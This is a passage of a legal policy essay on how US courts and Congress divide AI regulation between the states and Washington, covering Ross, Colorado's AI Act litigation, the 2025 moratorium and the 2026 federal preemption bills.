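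Six justices kept the burden test, and Barrett would apply it in some cases. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Rubenstein states in a footnote that a majority found the producers had failed the test, but only four justices found no substantial burden. The law survived because Barrett, who thought the burden was substantial, believed no court could weigh it against a moral objection to cruelty.

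This correction gives opponents of state AI laws more grounds for a challenge than Rubenstein's account suggests. Chief Justice John Roberts was troubled by the claim that pork production is so interconnected that farmers would have to comply even if they did not want to sell in California. Immediate compliance costs came to about $13 per pig. AI companies could make a similar argument about a model that they train once and sell everywhere. Barrett's position also makes it risky for a legislature to defend its AI law by the money it saves consumers. Those benefits are easier to compare with the industry's costs, which makes it easier for her to apply the test.

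It is uncertain how often courts will use the test. The Congressional Research Service concluded that challengers would now have to allege discrimination before a court would weigh burdens and benefits. Denning reads the separate opinions as preserving the test for laws that do not discriminate, which better fits the vote count. Still, the majority called for "extreme caution" before striking down a democratically adopted state law, and Rubenstein reasonably expects courts to use the test sparingly.

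### Colorado's act under the three tests

Rubenstein uses Colorado's 2024 AI Act to show what *Ross* means for AI. The act's duty of care reached companies based elsewhere that did business in Colorado. A company could avoid the act by staying out of the state, but some would probably have changed their products nationwide instead. Before *Ross*, that nationwide effect could have raised a serious constitutional objection. Now, he writes, it is "a predictable by-product of state autonomy in a national economy".

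The act would probably have passed the excessive burden test, though that result is harder to predict. Its main benefit was fairness in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. Because that benefit is hard to put a price on, Gorsuch, Thomas and probably Barrett would have refused to weigh it against the burden. Based on the votes in *Ross*, a challenger would have needed all four dissenters and either Sotomayor or Kagan. Even the dissenters voted only to have a lower court reconsider the challenge to Proposition 12, not to strike the law down.

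A state AI law could be easier to challenge if it conflicts with another state's law. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices did not say how courts should treat laws that impose conflicting requirements on out-of-state companies. If Colorado required a bias correction that another state prohibited, a developer would have a better case than the pork producers, who could obey California's law without breaking another state's.

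Colorado's act would have had little trouble passing the discrimination test because it applied equally to local and outside companies. It would not have mattered if most of the affected developers were based elsewhere. The pork producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated everyone alike even though most of its costs fell outside California. A state that regulated only out-of-state developers would almost certainly fail the test.

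### The lawsuits of 2026

Colorado changed its law before a court had to settle these questions. After the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit in April, xAI agreed not to seek a preliminary injunction until the state finished writing its rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and focuses less on the technology and more on its results, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026).

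The dispute has continued since the repeal of the original act. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in early October that xAI's case was continuing, enforcement was still suspended and the attorney general would hold a hearing on rules for the new law on October 26. Two months after the repeal, a federal proposal against state AI laws singled out the old act's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

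The Justice Department memo that set up the AI Litigation Task Force listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one ground for suing states. Yet the department's complaint against Colorado's AI law does not mention the law's possible effects on other states, as Jenner & Block points out. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon publicly objected to the law on ideological grounds, saying it would make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The complaint cites the President's policy that AI companies should be free from cumbersome regulation, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* notes.

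The Justice Department has also backed xAI against Minnesota, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Minnesota banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment as the only basis for the suit. A victory on that basis would not shift power from the states to Washington, because the First Amendment also limits Congress.

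The judge refused xAI a temporary order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because the company had waited almost three months after the ban became law and had not shown irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Those reasons leave the free speech question largely open. xAI appealed on September 4.

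## How can Washington override the states or work with them?

Congress can override state AI laws by statute instead of leaving them to the courts. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend almost all of them.

### The 2025 moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a provision barring states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years. Rubenstein traces this moratorium to Adam Thierer's 2024 proposal for a "learning period" without new AI rules. Unlike the House provision, Thierer's pause would also have covered federal rules.

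Republicans attached the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress was passing through reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures that avoids the Senate filibuster. The bill's cuts to taxes and Medicaid drew most public attention. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

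In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have had to suspend their AI laws to receive new funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet infrastructure. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, recounts in *AI Federalism: The Right Way to Do Preemption* (2025) that supporters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and exempted laws that apply to AI in the same way as to everything else.

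The moratorium failed despite those concessions. Republican senators including Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley opposed it, as did labor unions, civil rights groups, 40 state attorneys general and 260 state legislators. The Republican Governors Association praised the rest of the bill but asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a compromise, but it collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote to keep it, opposed the whole bill and reportedly voted that way by mistake.

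The vote count makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, since Cruz himself must have voted for removal. Republicans tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed.

### Orders to states and rights for companies

Rubenstein argues that the House version would have been unconstitutional. Congress may regulate AI companies and preempt state laws that conflict with its rules. But under the anticommandeering doctrine, which the Supreme Court bases on the Tenth Amendment, it may not order states to pass, enforce or refrain from passing laws. Rubenstein first made this argument in *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium*, an essay for Just Security, and he repeats it in the article.

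His main authority is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Court struck down a federal statute that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The provision gave nobody a federal right to take bets and placed no federal restriction on anyone who did, so the Court saw it as "a direct command to the States". Rubenstein finds the same defect in the moratorium, which barred states from enforcing certain laws but gave AI companies neither duties nor rights. He adds that because the doctrine is a flat prohibition, a strong national interest such as competition with China would not make the moratorium constitutional.

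The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the closest comparison. It forbids states from enacting or enforcing laws relating to an airline's "rates, routes, or services", which also sounds like an order to states. But in *Murphy*, the Court read the act as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal limits. Rubenstein says this reading was possible because the act was part of a comprehensive federal scheme for airlines. Congress had no such scheme for AI.

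A defender of the moratorium could use the Court's method to read the provision as giving AI companies a right to operate without state AI rules. Rubenstein replies that the right must be more than a by-product of restraining the states, because otherwise Congress could describe any order to a state as preemption. That is a good answer to a bare prohibition like the House text, but it doesn't settle how much federal regulation must accompany the right, and the airline act itself removed much federal regulation.

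Bullock accepts that Congress may sometimes preempt state rules without replacing them, and he cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which limits state taxes on internet access, as a second example after the airline act. (A strict version of Rubenstein's test might endanger the tax act too.) He objects instead to the moratorium's scope. The airline act left most state aviation law alone, including airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage, while the moratorium would have overridden nearly every state law written for AI.

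The moratorium's defenders also appealed to the founding. National Law Review's *Preempting Fragmentation* (2025) recalls James Madison's complaint that separate state regulations under the Articles of Confederation set the states against one another. Madison's experience explains why the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce, and Rubenstein accepts that this power covers AI. The parties in *Murphy* disputed how Congress may use such a power.

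Congress could probably fix the defect by giving developers an explicit federal right to build and sell AI systems. Rubenstein agrees that this can be enough, but he thinks the doctrine affects more than drafting because it forces Congress to debate a policy for AI companies and answer for it. He thinks Congress would find that difficult.

### Paying states not to regulate

Cruz's rewrite largely avoided the *Murphy* problem, because a state can refuse federal money. But the Supreme Court limits the conditions Congress may attach to grants. A condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the purpose of the grant, and cannot be coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold a small share of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it stopped Congress from threatening states'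 existing Medicaid funds to make them expand the program.

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published an AI Action Plan that revived the idea without Congress. It directed the Office of Management and Budget to restrict "AI-related" funding to states whose AI regulations the administration considered "burdensome" or "unduly restrictive". Rubenstein responded a week later with *The AI Action Plan and Federalism*, also published by Just Security.

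Rubenstein argues that the plan fails the clarity requirement because it does not define a burdensome regulation. "AI-related" funding is just as vague, and could include money for research, schools, broadband or policing. The condition may also be unrelated to the purpose of the grants. For example, a state that regulated AI in hiring could lose a federal transportation grant for improving traffic flow. Whether the threat is coercive depends on how much money is at stake and whether the administration targets funds that states already receive. Rubenstein concedes that officials could apply the plan more narrowly than its wording suggests.

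His last objection is that the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress, so the executive branch may not invent its own conditions on funding. He adds that the Senate's vote against a similar condition "leaves no doubt about Congress's intentions". This overstates the evidence, because one chamber's decision to drop a provision from a budget bill is not a law. But the objection does not depend on the vote, since a new condition requires authority from a statute whether or not the Senate considered it.

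### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, took the plan further by creating the task force that sues states and putting at risk part of the same BEAD money the Senate had fought over. It also directed the White House science office to recommend a statute preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). According to the National Law Review, the order would probably face difficult challenges in court.

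Rubenstein had finished the article by then, but most of his objections still apply. His objection about Congress's control of spending applies most directly, though its strength will vary from grant to grant. An agency has some room to consider a state's AI laws if the statute lets it choose among applicants on broad criteria, but much less if Congress has already decided who gets the money and on what terms. His objection about vagueness would be weaker if officials published a list of the state laws that put funds at risk. The administration would still have to explain how a state's rule on hiring software relates to laying broadband cable.

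Rubenstein's arguments about spending do not affect the lawsuits in which the Justice Department has backed xAI, because those suits must be decided on other constitutional grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

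A funding threat can work even if a court would strike it down. A legislator who fears for the state's broadband grant may drop an AI bill, and no judge will review that decision. Rubenstein suspected that the Action Plan was vague for this reason. An essay in Lawfare calls the result "managed federalism", in which states keep their legal power to regulate AI but federal pressure discourages them from using it.

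### Ways to work together

Rubenstein would rather Washington recruit the states through cooperative federalism, in which states help carry out policy within a framework set by federal law. He offers illustrations, writing that a full prescription would need more space than the article has. He expects small, targeted programs long before any large one.

The simplest way for Washington to work with the states is shared enforcement. Congress would write an AI rule and let state attorneys general enforce it alongside federal officials, as they already do with some federal laws on consumer products. The states would add staff and local knowledge, and they could still sue violators if an industry captured the federal regulator.

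Under conditional preemption, federal law displaces a state's law unless the state joins a federal program. Workplace safety regulation already works roughly this way. A state can run its own program if federal officials approve it as at least as effective as the federal one, and otherwise federal standards apply. A similar AI law might let a state supervise hiring software under an approved plan, while federal officials supervised it in states that declined.

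Congress would also have to decide whether its standards were minimums or maximums. A state could require more testing of medical AI than a federal minimum, for example, but not more than a federal maximum. Rubenstein thinks maximums might suit uses of AI where overregulation would damage national interests.

Congress can also use funding to influence the states. Several states run AI sandboxes separately, and Congress could fund a national program to share their results among the states. It could also make grants conditional on a state adopting the federal AI Risk Management Framework, or forbid local police to spend federal money on drones with facial recognition.

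If a statute allows it, a federal agency can waive a federal requirement so that a state can try something else. Waivers also give the President bargaining power over the states. Rubenstein's example is the Affordable Care Act. The Obama administration used waiver renewals to push states toward insurance exchanges that complied with the act, and the first Trump administration used the same process to let states depart from it. A President who disliked state AI rules could demand that states repeal them in exchange for a waiver.

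Finally, Rubenstein wants AI rules to include ways of changing them. A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless lawmakers renew it, and a mandatory review makes them reconsider it on a schedule. For instance, Congress might let a reporting requirement for AI developers lapse after three years unless it had proved useful.

The list is practical, and other fields have used most of these tools for decades. But Rubenstein does not choose between a federal minimum and a federal maximum, the issue that most divides the industry from the states. He calls that choice a political decision.

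### Bullock's rules for preemption

Bullock thinks the federal government should ideally take the lead on frontier AI, because developing it is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He wants preemption to cover roughly the same subjects as the federal policy that comes with it, so a federal whistleblower law would displace state whistleblower laws but not state laws on self-driving cars. He also wants the preempted categories to be narrow and well understood, and preemption to end soon enough for Congress to correct its mistakes. If Congress wants nobody to regulate an area, he thinks it should decide that openly instead of promising rules later.

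His evidence is the history of electricity regulation. American cities regulated electric power first, and states began to take over in 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal commission control of wholesale electricity in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when a power plant had to be within a few miles of its customers. Bullock cites *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study of how Congress handled earlier technologies, for the similar conclusion that legislators need not settle the whole division of authority at once.

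Bullock and Rubenstein both want the division of power to develop through trial and revision, but Bullock is more willing to let Congress take subjects away from the states, provided it knows what it is taking. He does not always follow his first rule. He praises Dean Ball's plan to pair federal transparency rules for AI developers with three years of preemption in four areas, including algorithmic pricing and discrimination, even though transparency rules do not replace a law against discriminatory pricing. Bullock likes the plan because it names the laws it would displace, though he considers its "mental health" category too broad and suggests that two years would be safer than three.

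### The bills of 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. The draft runs 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on frontier AI that grew out of the draft.

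The comparison below relies on two documents from Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | House moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for AI companies | None | Safety frameworks, outside audits, incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model |
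| State laws displaced | Nearly all laws specific to AI | Laws aimed at the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| State laws left alone | Few | General laws, common-law claims, rules on AI use | General laws, rules on AI use, protections for minors, state purchasing |
| Length of preemption | Ten years | Three years | No limit given in the summary |
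| State attorneys general | No role | May receive reports and seek injunctions | May receive reports and sue for penalties or injunctions |

Both 2026 texts regulate companies directly, so they should survive the *Murphy* objection. They also adopt something close to the division between models and uses that Ball and Rozenshtein proposed in 2024. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while state laws on companion chatbots would remain. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets the same three laws.

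The FRONTIER Act meets Bullock's first standard better than the draft does, because it confines preemption to the subjects it regulates. The draft would displace any state law that specifically targeted the development of AI models, but its requirements for frameworks and audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A state rule for smaller developers could therefore disappear without a comparable federal one to replace it. The draft does better on duration, since it would force Congress to reconsider after three years.

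The FRONTIER Act includes shared enforcement, the first of Rubenstein's options, but strictly limits it. The largest developers would have to hire federally licensed organizations to assess their safety measures. A state attorney general who had opted in could sue a developer that violated these requirements for up to $1 million per violation per day (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The state would normally have to notify the U.S. Attorney General first. If federal officials had already sued over the same violation, the state could not sue while that case was pending. If they sued after the state did, the state's case would stop and would resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits.

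These limits spare companies from defending the same conduct against two governments, but they also weaken the protection against capture that Rubenstein values. States could act if Washington did nothing, but a slow or half-hearted federal lawsuit would hold them back. States would also be enforcing rules written by a federal official.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but doubted they would move quickly. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast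 November's midterm elections, though she thinks the results could bring a federal standard. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.
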